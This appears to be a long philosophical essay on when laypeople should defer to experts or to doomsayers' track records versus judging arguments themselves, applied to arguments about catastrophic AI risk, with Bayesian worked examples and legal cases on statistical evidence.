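Some philosophers recommend deference even without evidence that a particular reader is gullible. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct without having the evidence for either, and he doubts he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He considers such beliefs rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. In his view, "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Laypeople may raise objections, he argues, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection matters, so a layperson may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good. Physicists also rely on each other in this way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors,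 many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig also argues that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such charges matter much less among experts, who can test each other's arguments and will expose a biased colleague. This agrees with Yudkowsky's condition that the hearer must be able to follow the argument. By Hardwig's standard, a newspaper reader who sees Anthropic's staff warn of extinction is entitled to care that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. That fact is much less useful to an alignment researcher who can examine the warning itself.

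Michael Huemer asks in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* how an ordinary person should settle a public controversy. You can adopt the view of most experts (Credulity), assess the arguments yourself (Critical Thinking), or suspend judgement. He compares this to choosing between two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you can use only one, you should never pick the second, even if it is your own eyes. He argues that when the experts agree, thinking for yourself leads you either to their conclusion, so you gain nothing, or to a different one, in which case you are probably wrong. When they disagree despite their advantages, you are unlikely to do better, so you should suspend judgement.

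Huemer supports this with the example of a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied moral philosophy thoroughly, and tells a professor that ethical non-cognitivism is correct (roughly, the view that moral statements cannot be true or false). The report would not convince the professor. But the student could know as much as the professor about how often careful students reach opposite conclusions, and Huemer cannot see why the student should trust the result any more than the professor does.

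If a friend of about your own ability read a book on AI risk and came back convinced, that might not change your estimate much. In that case, your own conviction after reading it should not change your estimate much either, unless you can judge the steps of its argument better than your friend can. You have seen those steps, and your friend's report leaves them out, but seeing them helps only if you can tell whether they are sound.

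Huemer allows exceptions. You have to think for yourself about matters that nobody discusses publicly, such as a decision in your own life. You may also do better than the experts if they are biased, but you need evidence that they are more biased than ordinary people, not just that they might be biased. He rejects the compromise of weighing your own assessment alongside the experts' opinions, because your assessment would deserve very little weight and you would probably give it too much.

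That last argument depends on how much people overrate themselves, and it leaves out other reasons to think for oneself. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) describes a tension between valuing intellectual independence and taking the best route to the truth, which is typically to rely on someone else. A person might read about AI risk to understand the subject but still accept other people's estimates of the risk.

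### Preemption

Linda Zagzebski goes further than Hardwig. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she summarizes the thesis, called preemption, that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons on the matter instead of being added to them. She models it on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority and borrows his example of an investor who is deciding whether to sell some shares and has an adviser who makes better decisions. Whenever the investor overrules the adviser, the result depends on the investor's own poorer judgement, so the investor can match the adviser's record only by always following the advice.

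Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. An investor either sells or does not, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. On Huemer's percentages, an expert is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a hearer on 60%. A hearer who always follows the expert is therefore wrong on 20% of the questions. If the two make their mistakes independently, a hearer who forms a belief only when they agree is wrong on 8%, but is right on 48% and has no opinion on the other 44%. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that how often a hearer should do so depends on how much worse it is to believe a falsehood than to miss a truth.

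The hearer in this example has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the hearer judged no better than chance, with a ratio of 1, agreement with the expert would provide no evidence, and 20% of the remaining beliefs would still be wrong. Keren's objection therefore works only for hearers with some ability to judge, and they should not ignore their own reading completely.

Keren also denies that being a poor judge is enough to justify relying on someone else. Al is confused about some subject and knows that Sue, a second-year student, is also very likely to get it wrong, though slightly less likely than he is. This does not justify Al in believing whatever Sue believes. An authority must have good reasons of her own, and other people's beliefs can rest on those reasons when they take her word. A count of failed prophecies may still be evidence about AI, but nobody can defer to it as an authority, because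 the people who compiled it need not know anything about AI.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, writes that an expert's judgement screens off the layperson's other reasons, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's slogan. His example is a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events must either be simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein almost certainly took that experience into account and weighed it better than she could. If she now adds it to his verdict, she may count it twice or give it the wrong weight, and either mistake would move her away from the better judgement. Her experience therefore no longer counts as evidence, just as an object's looking red is no longer evidence that it is red once you know that a red lamp is shining on it. Jan Constantin helped Grundmann develop the argument, and Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption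 and Predatory Behavior*, defends a more limited version of the thesis.

Grundmann also limits the thesis to cases where Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacked, that his verdict rests on something outside physics, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable verdict. Even then, she gives up only her reasons from physics and may still use logic, other sciences and social evidence, such as how many other experts agree. For example, a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can refuse them, because the patient would have heard if other doctors prescribed such amounts.

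A layperson who applied this to a book on AI risk would set aside its reasoning and rely on who accepts it, which is the opposite of the strong claim. But Grundmann's conditions are hard to meet here. AI risk has no universally recognized expert like Einstein, and well-informed people who have seen much the same evidence reach very different estimates.

### Experts, new dangers and sceptics

Alexander, Hardwig and Huemer all send the layperson to people who know the subject, not to statistics about doomsayers. When reading other cranks showed Alexander how gullible he was, he turned to professors of archaeology and did not count how often books about wandering planets had been right. A reader who distrusts their own assessment of the AI argument should therefore ask what AI researchers believe. If the relevant experts put the risk at 10%, the failures of street preachers would be a poor reason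 to go lower. Being unable to judge the arguments supports Senator Sanders, who cited the experts' worries, more than Jensen Huang, who cited the doomers' record.

The track record becomes more useful when a layperson cannot tell who the experts are. Someone who builds AI systems knows how they work, but may have no special skill at predicting their effects on society. Hardwig observes that a layperson who asks questions can expose only the more obvious quacks. Past forecasts are easier to check, since anyone can see whether a dated prediction came true. AI researchers' earlier forecasts are therefore relevant to how far we should trust those researchers now, though Paul Ehrlich's forecasts about population are not obviously relevant to that.

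If the experts disagree, Hardwig and Huemer recommend suspending judgement. A hearer who does so can still have reason to be cautious, just as a driver with no opinion about whether a bridge will hold has a good reason not to cross it.

A more serious problem is that a hearer who refuses all new arguments cannot learn of a new danger. If everyone in the river town, including the engineers, gave every argument about the levee a ratio of 1, nobody would respond to the seepage. Alexander accepts this. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. But he is glad some exist, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong and publicize it until ordinary people will consider it. Huemer likewise addresses his paper to professional philosophers, since experts cannot settle a question by deferring to one another.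 Refusing to be argued into things is therefore a policy for laypeople who can count on others to examine the arguments.

The policy also takes time to work. Alexander praises doctors for ignoring new studies until the medical establishment has put them through repeated trials and meta-analyses. Doctors can usually wait, because a good drug will still be good in ten years. If Coxon's former colleagues are right about the end of the decade, waiting for the experts to agree could be fatal. Cranks can claim urgency too, so it is no reason to be convinced, but it can be a reason to have someone competent check the argument soon, just as a resident who puts the chance of a flood at only 5% may still want an engineer to look at the levee.

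The same distrust must apply to sceptical arguments. Velikovsky's critics convinced Alexander as easily as Velikovsky did. A reader who cannot judge the case for AI risk probably can't judge Marcus's objections to it either, and learns as little from finding the case silly as from finding it compelling. The appeal to failed prophets is also an argument. It is much shorter than the case for AI risk, so errors have less room to accumulate, but people have repeated and polished it for a long time. Some of those who use it have a stake in the outcome, including Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI systems run on. A hearer who ignores alarming arguments but accepts reassuring ones lowers the prior a little each time instead of keeping it.

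Readers could estimate their own ratio by repeating Alexander's experiment with AI. They would read the best case for catastrophe and the best case against it, preferably alternating several times. Someone who finds each side unanswerable in turn has a ratio close to 1. Someone who still prefers one side afterwards, and can point to the step where the other fails, may have a higher one. But the readers who most need this test may be the worst at judging their own results. Grundmann cites work by psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning suggesting that people with little competence in a subject tend not to realize it.

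## The view that argument and base rate both count

Most people who read a long argument for AI risk can judge some of it. They notice bad steps more often than they would by chance, but they also miss some. Yudkowsky's essay is about a listener who can follow everything, and Alexander's is about a reader who finds true and false theories equally convincing. A reader between these extremes can use both the argument and the track record of the people who make it, because they may mistake a sound argument for an unsound one, or the reverse.

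### Soundness and reading

An argument for a coming catastrophe is sound, as the term is used here, if its premises are true and make the catastrophe very likely. Suppose the catastrophe happens in 90% of the cases where the argument is sound and in 5% of the cases where it isn't. These percentages are the same whoever wrote the argument, so once a reader knows whether it is sound, the writer's class adds no information about whether the catastrophe will happen. A reader who somehow knew that the argument was sound should put the probability at 90%, regardless of the writer.

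Suppose also that sound arguments make up 2% of those from class A and 30% of those from class B. Someone who knows the class but has not read the argument should put the probability of catastrophe at

class A: (0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.067, or about 7%

class B: (0.30 × 0.90) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.305, or about 31%

These figures are also the base rates about warners for the two classes.

Readers can observe only whether an argument convinces them, which is an imperfect sign that it is sound. Suppose a reader finds 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones convincing. Of 1,000 class A arguments, 20 are sound and 980 are unsound. The reader is convinced by 18 of the sound ones and 294 of the unsound ones. So only 18 of the 312 convincing arguments, or 5.8%, are sound, which makes the probability of catastrophe about 10%. Of 1,000 class B arguments, 480 convince the reader and 270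 of those are sound, which makes the probability about 53%.

An expert who finds 95% of sound arguments convincing and only 1% of unsound ones does much better:

| Who is judging | Catastrophe, class A | Catastrophe, class B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has not read the argument | 7% | 31% | 24 |
| A convinced ordinary reader (90% and 30%) | 10% | 53% | 43 |
| A convinced expert (95% and 1%) | 61% | 88% | 27 |
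| A convinced perfect reader (100% and 0%) | 90% | 90% | 0 |

An expert who dismissed class A's argument without reading it, because of its source, would stay at 7% when reading it could have justified 61%. But even after reading it, the expert should be much less confident than if the same argument had come from class B.

An argument's class still affects the odds that it is sound after an imperfect reader is convinced by it. Before anyone reads the argument, those odds are 1 to 49 for class A and 3 to 7 for class B, so class B's odds are 21 times as high. Being convinced multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, which is 3 for the ordinary reader and 95 for the expert. The odds become 3 to 49 and 9 to 7 for the ordinary reader, and 95 to 49 and 285 to 7 for the expert. Class B's odds remain 21 times class A's for every reader who is ever convinced by an unsound argument, however rarely.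 Skilled reading therefore outweighs the base rate about warners but doesn't make it irrelevant. The base rate is irrelevant only if the reader is perfect, because a perfect reader is convinced only by sound arguments.

The table also shows that the class can matter more after reading than before. Without reading, one should think that an argument from either class is probably unsound. If a moderately good reader finds the argument convincing, it is probably sound if it comes from class B, but the probability rises little if it comes from class A. The gap between the two probabilities is widest, at about 55 percentage points, for a reader with a likelihood ratio of about 11. To bring it below one point, a reader would need a ratio of roughly 3,900. Yudkowsky conceded that a speaker's authority still has a slight effect even when the hearer follows everything, but with these numbers the effect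 is slight only for extraordinarily good readers.

For the ordinary reader, a convincing argument from class A and an unconvincing one from class B lead to the same probability of catastrophe, about 10%. Such a reader learns as much from who wrote the argument as from the argument itself.

### When the two classes are not equally easy to read

All these results assume that the reader judges arguments from both classes equally well. Suppose instead that class A consists of gifted persuaders, whose unsound arguments convince the expert 10% of the time, while the figure for class B is still 1%. The expert's probability of catastrophe after a convincing argument from class A is then 19% instead of 61%. The odds that a convincing argument is sound are now 210 times as high for class B as for class A, so the class matters more after reading than the base rates alone would suggest.

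Readers' sympathies can affect how well they judge arguments. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* cites a meta-analysis in which political partisans found claims about politics more credible when their own side made them. Readers may therefore accept more bad arguments from a group of warners they sympathize with and reject more good arguments from a group they dislike.

The difference can also help class A. A street preacher's bad argument may be easy to spot, while finding an engineer's mistake may require engineering knowledge. If readers are convinced by 95% of sound arguments from either class, but by 1% of class A's unsound arguments and 21% of class B's, their greater ability to reject class A's unsound arguments exactly offsets class A's lower base rate. A convincing argument from either class then has a 61% chance of being sound. Being convinced therefore screens off the class even though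 readers' judgment is far from perfect, but this depends on these particular numbers and doesn't hold for arguments that fail to convince.

Even knowing whether an argument is sound might not make the class of people it came from irrelevant. The model assigns a 5% chance of catastrophe after any unsound argument, but competent people sometimes give poor reasons for a well-founded worry. If engineers who write bad memos about levees are still right about the levee 15% of the time, a resident who finds the flaw in such a memo should remain more worried than if a preacher had written it.

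### Does a judgement replace the evidence behind it?

Defenders of the strong claim can object that the model counts only the fact of being convinced as evidence, while a reader who has followed a proof also has the proof itself.

Weatherson examines this issue in general terms. Suppose a rational person judges from some evidence that a claim is true. Other people can treat her judgement as a reason to believe the claim. But if she adds it to her own evidence, she seems to count the same evidence twice, since her judgement rested only on that evidence. She could avoid this by saying that her evidence screens off her judgement, so that the judgement gives her no further reason to believe the claim. Or she could say that her judgement screens off her evidence, so that once she has made up her mind, she can rely only on the fact that she did. Weatherson calls this second principle "Judgments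 Screen Evidence" and argues that it is false.

The principle sounds strange, but it would explain a reaction that many people share. In an example Weatherson adapts from the philosopher David Christensen, someone makes a simple, correct deduction and then learns that she has taken a drug that badly impairs logical thinking. Christensen thinks she should become less confident in her conclusion. Yet her premises still entail it, and the drug has no bearing on whether they are true. Her loss of confidence makes sense if the only evidence she can still count is her own judgement, which she now knows is unreliable.

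The bad track record of past doomsayers can work much like the drug. It is evidence that readers are in a situation where people who feel convinced are often mistaken, even though it does not contradict any premise of the argument.

If judgements screen evidence, an ordinary reader can use only their verdict on the argument, and the model's 10% and 53% are the right answers. The converse principle, that evidence screens judgements, suits the strong claim better. Under that principle, a reader who has correctly followed a sound argument can rely on the argument itself, even if they would also have accepted 30% of unsound ones.

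One of Weatherson's objections uses a case he calls Cautious Hospital. Helen, a doctor, has been on duty for twelve hours, and doctors in the story are usually too cautious by then. She is an exception but has no reason to think so. She judges that a patient in discomfort should probably get 100 micrograms of a certain drug. That dose would be harmful on some realistic explanations of the symptoms, but further tests could rule those explanations out. If her judgement replaced the medical evidence, she could correct it for the usual excess of caution and prescribe the drug at once. Weatherson considers this a horrible breach of good practice.

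Helen should order the tests, but her case is weaker evidence against a principle about belief than it looks. She could become somewhat more confident that the drug is right and still test, because the harm from being wrong is much worse than the discomfort of waiting. Weatherson himself appeals to a doctor's duty of care to explain why an exhausted doctor should have a prescription checked.

His regress argument does not depend on how anyone should act. If a judgement screens off the evidence for it, the thinker is left with the fact that she made the judgement. She can then form a new judgement from that fact, and the new judgement should screen off the old one. This can repeat without end, so eventually she has no evidence left.

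A defender might stop the regress by allowing only judgements that a person would still endorse after learning that she had made them. Weatherson replies with the example of a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. Whenever his confidence in a result is x, the right figure is x + sin(2πx)/50. At 80%, for instance, he should be at about 78%. The only levels that need no correction are 0, 50% and 100%. The proposal would therefore forbid him to think that a much stronger team will probably win, which is clearly worse than being slightly overconfident.

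One could also stipulate that the regress stops after the first judgement. But Weatherson points out that if it must stop somewhere, the evidence itself is the more natural place. A woman who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and nothing else should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, even if she has got simple sums wrong before.

This argument shows that a verdict does not always replace the reasons for it, but it gives only limited support to the strong claim. Weatherson distinguishes basic steps of reasoning, which people may take without first showing that they are reliable, from methods that need such backing. Inferring a claim from the denial of its denial may be a basic step, but someone who has no idea whether a kitchen scale works should not trust its reading. Judging the disputed parts of the case for AI catastrophe, such as whether training will give machines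 the aims their developers intend, is much more like reading the scale. Readers need some reason to trust their own sense of what is plausible there, and evidence that similar arguments have misled similar readers weakens that reason.

### Kelly's total evidence view

Rejecting the principle also doesn't establish its converse, since a person's evidence and her judgement might both count. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* defends a position of this kind, the Total Evidence View. On this view, what someone should believe depends on both the first-order evidence, such as data and arguments, and the higher-order evidence about how well people have judged it.

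In Kelly's main example, a mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to her colleagues one by one, and each examines it independently and wrongly declares it unsound. Kelly says she should still become less confident, because she has no God's-eye view from which to see that she is right. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, then the first colleague's verdict should already have lowered it a little.

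A person with a proof still has very strong evidence, even if a colleague mistakenly disagrees. Kelly opposes the Equal Weight View, on which two equally able people who disagree should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. He thinks this view lets psychological facts about who believes what outweigh all other evidence. If two such people examine strong evidence for a claim and only one judges it correctly, Kelly thinks their disagreement pulls the reasonable level of confidence towards 50%, but the original evidence keeps it above 50%.

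Kelly argues that neither kind of evidence counts for more in general. If your friend calculates that each diner's share of a restaurant bill is $450, and the whole bill is less than that, you can dismiss the answer however good the friend usually is at arithmetic. At the other extreme, enough independent opinions can make the original evidence almost irrelevant. Opinions count for much less when they aren't independent. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. If students believe something because their teacher does, their opinions add little evidence beyond the teacher's own. Likewise, if a thousand readers found the same book on AI risk convincing because a friend recommended it, their agreement amounts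 to far fewer than a thousand separate checks.

Kelly writes about disagreement between equals, but his account of higher-order evidence also fits the track record of doomsayers. He compares such evidence to knowing that you are drunk while you choose between two job offers. Being drunk is no reason to prefer either job, but it is a reason to be less sure that you have weighed them properly. Similarly, the failures of past doomsayers are not evidence about how AI systems behave, but they can give a reader reason to be less sure of having spotted every weakness in a doomsayer's argument.

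The Total Evidence View and the soundness model still differ on the reader who correctly recognizes a sound argument. Kelly holds that someone who correctly recognizes what the evidence supports has more reason to believe it than someone who makes a mistake and feels equally sure. So of the 312 convincing arguments from class A, the 18 sound ones might entitle the reader to more than 10% confidence. Kelly admits that correct reasoning comes with no signal and can feel the same as a mistake. His distinction may well be right as an account of what justifies a belief, but it is hard to follow as advice, because a reader who resolves to trust only the arguments they truly recognize as sound will go on trusting the same 312.

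Kelly emphasises the evidence a person still has. He imagines two people, equally good at arithmetic, who add up ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone reads them out, forgetting each number as they go. One gets 5,863 and the other gets 5,883. Neither can reconstruct the sum, so they have only the two conflicting answers to go on and should favour neither. Someone who read a book on AI risk two years ago, and now remembers only that it was convincing, is in much the same position. The track record of people who write such books should matter more to this reader now than on the day they finished the book, and should matter less again if they reread it.

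### Elga's rule about advisers

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) argues that if an argument convinces you but not other intelligent people, their disagreement alone does not justify concluding that they are poor judges of the subject.

Elga asks you to imagine watching a series of horse races with a friend whom you consider as good a judge as yourself. Whenever you disagree about which horse won, you give yourself a 70% chance of being right. You never learn the official results. After many disagreements, you would be extremely confident that your friend had made most of the mistakes, and so that you were the better judge. That is absurd, since you have only compared your friend's answers with your own. Elga concludes that you should set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and judge how likely you are to be right from what you know about the circumstances of the disagreement.

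Weatherson thinks this rule depends on the principle that judgements screen evidence. If you still have the evidence and can see that your friend has misread it, you seem to have an excellent reason to think less of your friend's judgement. Kelly makes a similar objection using the example of a seminar. Another student seems as sensible as you at the first meeting, but over the following weeks relies on flimsy arguments and answers objections badly. By the end of term it may be reasonable to stop treating the student as an equal, even though your only grounds are the disputes themselves. That depends on whether the arguments really were flimsy or you were too dogmatic to see their merits.

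Kelly also worries that Elga's rule makes the order of discovery matter too much. If you first learn of all the moral questions on which you and a friend disagree, you may never come to regard the friend as an equal. If you first learn of the questions on which you agree, you will, and the rule then seems to forbid you to revise that judgment when the disagreements emerge. Elga has a partial answer, because he does not require you to go back to an opinion you held earlier. You set aside only your reasoning about the question in dispute, so everything else you know about the friend can count, in whatever order you learned it.

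This answer makes the rule much more permissive in practice. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann may judge Beth unreliable on abortion because she thinks Beth is wrong about these related matters. People who disagree about AI risk usually also disagree about how fast AI is improving, how well current methods control it and how governments will react. Each side can therefore judge the other less reliable because of these related disagreements without breaking Elga's rule.

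The rule does exclude some common arguments. A reader convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss Gary Marcus as incompetent merely because Marcus rejects their conclusion. Similarly, a sceptic can't treat Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger as evidence of poor judgement and then dismiss the estimate because Hubinger has poor judgement. And no one can count predictions of AI catastrophe that have not yet come due among the doomers' past failures, because whether those predictions are false is the question in dispute.

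Elga does let you count an answer's apparent absurdity against it. If you calculate that each diner's share of a modest bill is $28 and your friend calculates $280, you may favour your own answer, because before doing the sum you would have expected to be right if your friend's answer looked insane. Many people find the idea of extinction by AI insane in the same way. By Elga's standard, the weight their reaction deserves depends on how well they have told insane ideas from merely unfamiliar ones in the past, and arithmetic gives much better practice at this than new technology does.

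### Can a good argument rescue its author's reputation?

So far, the reader has taken the author's class as fixed and used it to judge the argument. But an unusually careful argument may also make readers think that its author is unlike the other people in the class.

Psychologists who study argument with Bayes' rule measure an argument's strength by its likelihood ratio, as Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) do in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, and ask how much a fact about the speaker should change that ratio. By this measure, some personal attacks are reasonable, though traditional textbooks treat them as a fallacy. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, showed that the content of a report and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio, and that a source of doubtful reliability limits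 how far even excellent evidence can move a belief. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise reports by coin toss. A hearer who starts at 50% cannot get beyond 80% on this source's word, however conclusive the reported evidence would be if genuine.

In their first experiment, 97 school students read short dialogues, such as one about whether a drug was safe. One speaker had learned of either one experiment or fifty that found no side effects. The source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the other speaker should be. More evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and the two together raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

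The second experiment measured how much 120 undergraduates changed their own beliefs about an energy drink. When the message was of medium quality, it changed their beliefs significantly more if it came from a consumer watchdog than if it came from the circular email. When the message was strong, with figures and references to scientific tests, the source made no significant difference.

With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the source, so it is weak evidence that an argument screens off its source. The strong message also relied on a claim that independent tests had found a 6% improvement in athletes' speed. Readers could not check this, and a sender of junk email can invent a test result as easily as a slogan, so the students probably should not have ignored the source, if they did.

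Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether content also changes what people think of the source. Participants rated the reliability of a person, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict called Michael, then rated it again after reading a claim attributed to that person. A plausible claim, such as that drinking a lot helps a severe cough, raised the ratings by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 in both samples. An implausible claim, such as that valium helps, lowered them by 1.1 points in the first sample, recruited mostly through a Swedish university. In the second, recruited online, the drop was only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no change. According to *Whom to trust?*, the most straightforward way to infer a source's credibility is to check whether its messages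 are correct, since the label "expert" can be as misleading as the message.

This kind of inference tends to lower trust in people who warn of catastrophe, because their claims start out improbable. Suppose a hearer gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and thinks a stranger is equally likely to be reliable or to speak at random. If the stranger says the catastrophe will happen but gives no reasons, the hearer should raise its probability to about 14% but lower the probability that the stranger is reliable from 50% to 9%.

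A reader can learn more about an author from a detailed argument than from a bare announcement. Suppose about 5% of class A are careful writers, whose arguments are sound 30% of the time, as in class B. The rest are careless, and only 0.5% of their arguments are sound, so the rate for the whole class is about 2%. The expert from the earlier table now reads an argument by an unknown member of class A and finds it convincing. Careful writers convince this expert about twenty times as often as careless ones do, so the probability that the author is careful rises from 5% to about 51%. The expert may therefore conclude that this author has a good chance of being an exception.

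However, this should not make the expert more confident in the argument. The probability of catastrophe is still 61%, as it was before the expert knew about the mixture, because the class's overall 2% already allowed for its few careful writers. An expert who decided that such a good argument must come from a careful writer, moved the author to class B, and then adopted that class's figure of 88% would be counting the argument's quality twice. The author's improved reputation should affect only how the expert judges their other work. Their next argument starts with about a 16% chance of being sound, compared with 2% for an argument by a stranger from class A.

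An ordinary reader's being convinced is much weaker evidence that the author is careful, raising the probability only from 5% to about 8%. The reader should also expect to find about 31% of class A's arguments convincing, although only 2% are sound. If someone reads a discredited group's work and finds a third of it convincing, this may show that they are easily persuaded rather than that the group has been unfairly maligned. To tell which, they need to test their accuracy on questions whose answers they can check, just as Elga's racegoer needs the official results.

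## The view that class statistics are the wrong kind of evidence

The model of soundness and reading treats a class's track record as ordinary evidence, which a reader multiplies in with everything else. Some philosophers of law would object to including it at all. They think a statistic about a group, however accurate, is the wrong kind of evidence about what one member did, and that judging an individual requires individualized evidence. If this holds for people who warn of disaster as well as for defendants, then "such people are usually wrong" is a poor reply to an argument, even from someone who has not read it.

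### The Blue Bus

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, begin with two versions of a case in which a bus harms someone. In the first, a witness who is right about 70% of the time in such conditions says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts readily accept such testimony and may decide the case on it. In the second, nobody saw the bus clearly, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts typically do not hold the company liable on this evidence alone, although the probability that the bus belonged to the company is 70% in both versions.

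The second version closely resembles a real lawsuit. In February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver named Betty Smith into a parked car and did not stop. Rapid Transit was the only company that ran a bus line on that street, so the bus was probably theirs. A civil claim is supposed to succeed if it is more likely true than false, but she lost her case against the company and then her appeal. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, quotes the appeal judge, who said the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her claim somewhat, but that this was not enough.

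Dismissing an AI warning because most predictions of doom have failed seems rather like holding the Blue Bus Company liable for an accident because it runs most of the buses in town. Dismissing it after finding a false premise is more like relying on an eyewitness. Philosophers have tried to explain what the eyewitness adds, if not a higher probability, and their three best-known answers lead to different tests for the reasoning behind a dismissal.

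### Thomson's causal account

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, discusses a driver whom a weaving taxi forces off the road at night. Six out of ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab, so Thomson accepts a 60% probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident. She suspects that people still want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain the accident. And if an apparently drunk Red Cab driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, that driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor is explained by it.

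Thomson thinks the causal connection provides a guarantee. A jury that relies on market share can be right only by luck, whereas a jury that relies on the witness is not merely lucky if the taxi looked red to the witness because it was red. Thomson does not require the jury to be certain of this connection. In a civil case, the jury only has to think it more likely than not.

Statistics can meet her requirement if they point to a cause. Suppose an employer turns down a job applicant, who then shows that the racial make-up of the workforce differs greatly from the local population's. The figures suggest that the employer intends to discriminate, and this intention would explain both the figures and the rejection.

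Neither the failures of past doomsayers nor the safety of today's AI systems, if they are safe, caused the other, so only a common cause could connect them. One possible cause is a habit of collecting alarming facts and leaving out reassuring ones, which would explain both the earlier false alarms and a new one. The track record would then resemble the employer's figures. But the hearer needs a reason to think this particular warner has the habit, and sharing a label such as "alarmist" with past doomsayers is not enough.

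Mortini (2022), in *Knowledge, individualised evidence and luck*, objects that a causal connection does not rule out luck. In his example, a passer-by sees a blue bus hit a car and correctly reports it. However, the rival Red Bus Company was running many buses painted blue on the same route at the time, and the witness happened to see the one genuine Blue Bus. The bus caused the testimony in the ordinary way, yet a verdict based on that testimony would be correct only by luck.

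This objection matters for someone who has read an argument for AI risk. Suppose the argument is sound, but hundreds of equally convincing unsound ones are in circulation, and the reader could not have told them apart. The reader is then in the position of Mortini's witness. The number of unsound arguments is a fact about the class, so class statistics help to show how easily the reader could have gone wrong, even if the reader has case-specific evidence.

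Statistics can be causally connected to an offence and still seem inadequate as evidence of it. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, retells a case in which 80 people attend a concert but only ten seats were paid for. Oppy walks past, sees people slipping in free, and joins them. The high rate of gatecrashing helped to cause his offence, but convicting him on that basis seems no better than convicting anyone else there. Gardiner suggests that Thomson could reply that her account describes what is wrong with bare statistics in typical cases, but finds it unclear how a causal connection guarantees anything. For example, a witness may vaguely remember sandals because the culprit wore them, but such a memory is hardly a guarantee.

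### Sensitivity

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher appeal to sensitivity instead of causes. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you hold one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. You can be almost certain that it lost, but you don't know that it did, because you would have believed the same thing if it had won. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do seem to know, because the paper would most probably have printed your number if you had won. This is so even if the chance of a misprint makes the two beliefs equally likely to be wrong.

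The same holds for the buses. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses.

Class-based discounting fails this test. Suppose a hearer believes that an AI warning is false because such warnings usually are. If the warning were true, Paul Ehrlich's predictions about population would still have failed, and the hearer would have dismissed the warning for the same reason. Someone who inspects the levee in the river town does better, because the inspector would probably have found seepage if a flood were coming.

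A reader who has been convinced may fail the test too. Reading an argument makes a belief sensitive only to the extent that the facts limited what the author could write. If no catastrophe were coming, the argument might have been less convincing, provided it relies on experiments with AI systems that would then have turned out differently. But if its author could have written something equally persuasive whatever the facts, the reader would have believed it anyway.

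The test has odd results in court. Smith points out that a court may rely on a witness it has no reason to doubt, even if the witness is in fact lying or mistaken and the testimony is therefore insensitive. He also describes a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop and only one has paid. The police stop Joe, who has one of the televisions. Suppose he stole it on impulse when he saw the looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have gone home without one, so the evidence against him is sensitive. Convicting him on a 99% statistic still seems wrong. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann makes a related objection. He argues that Thomson's account and the sensitivity account both imply that a court can never convict an innocent person without being at fault.

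For predictions, the most damaging counterexample comes from Mortini. Maria takes a walk at the same time every day and always sees a blue bus on a certain street. One day there is an accident on that street. She does not see it, but she saw a blue bus shortly before it and can list all the earlier occasions when she saw one. Her testimony is good evidence that a blue bus was involved, but she would have said the same if a red bus had strayed onto the route. Most beliefs that rest on long experience are like this. A resident who expects the levee to hold tonight because it has held on five thousand other nights would expect the same on the night it broke. That expectation is insensitive but reasonable, so insensitivity does not show that class-based discounting is a mistake.

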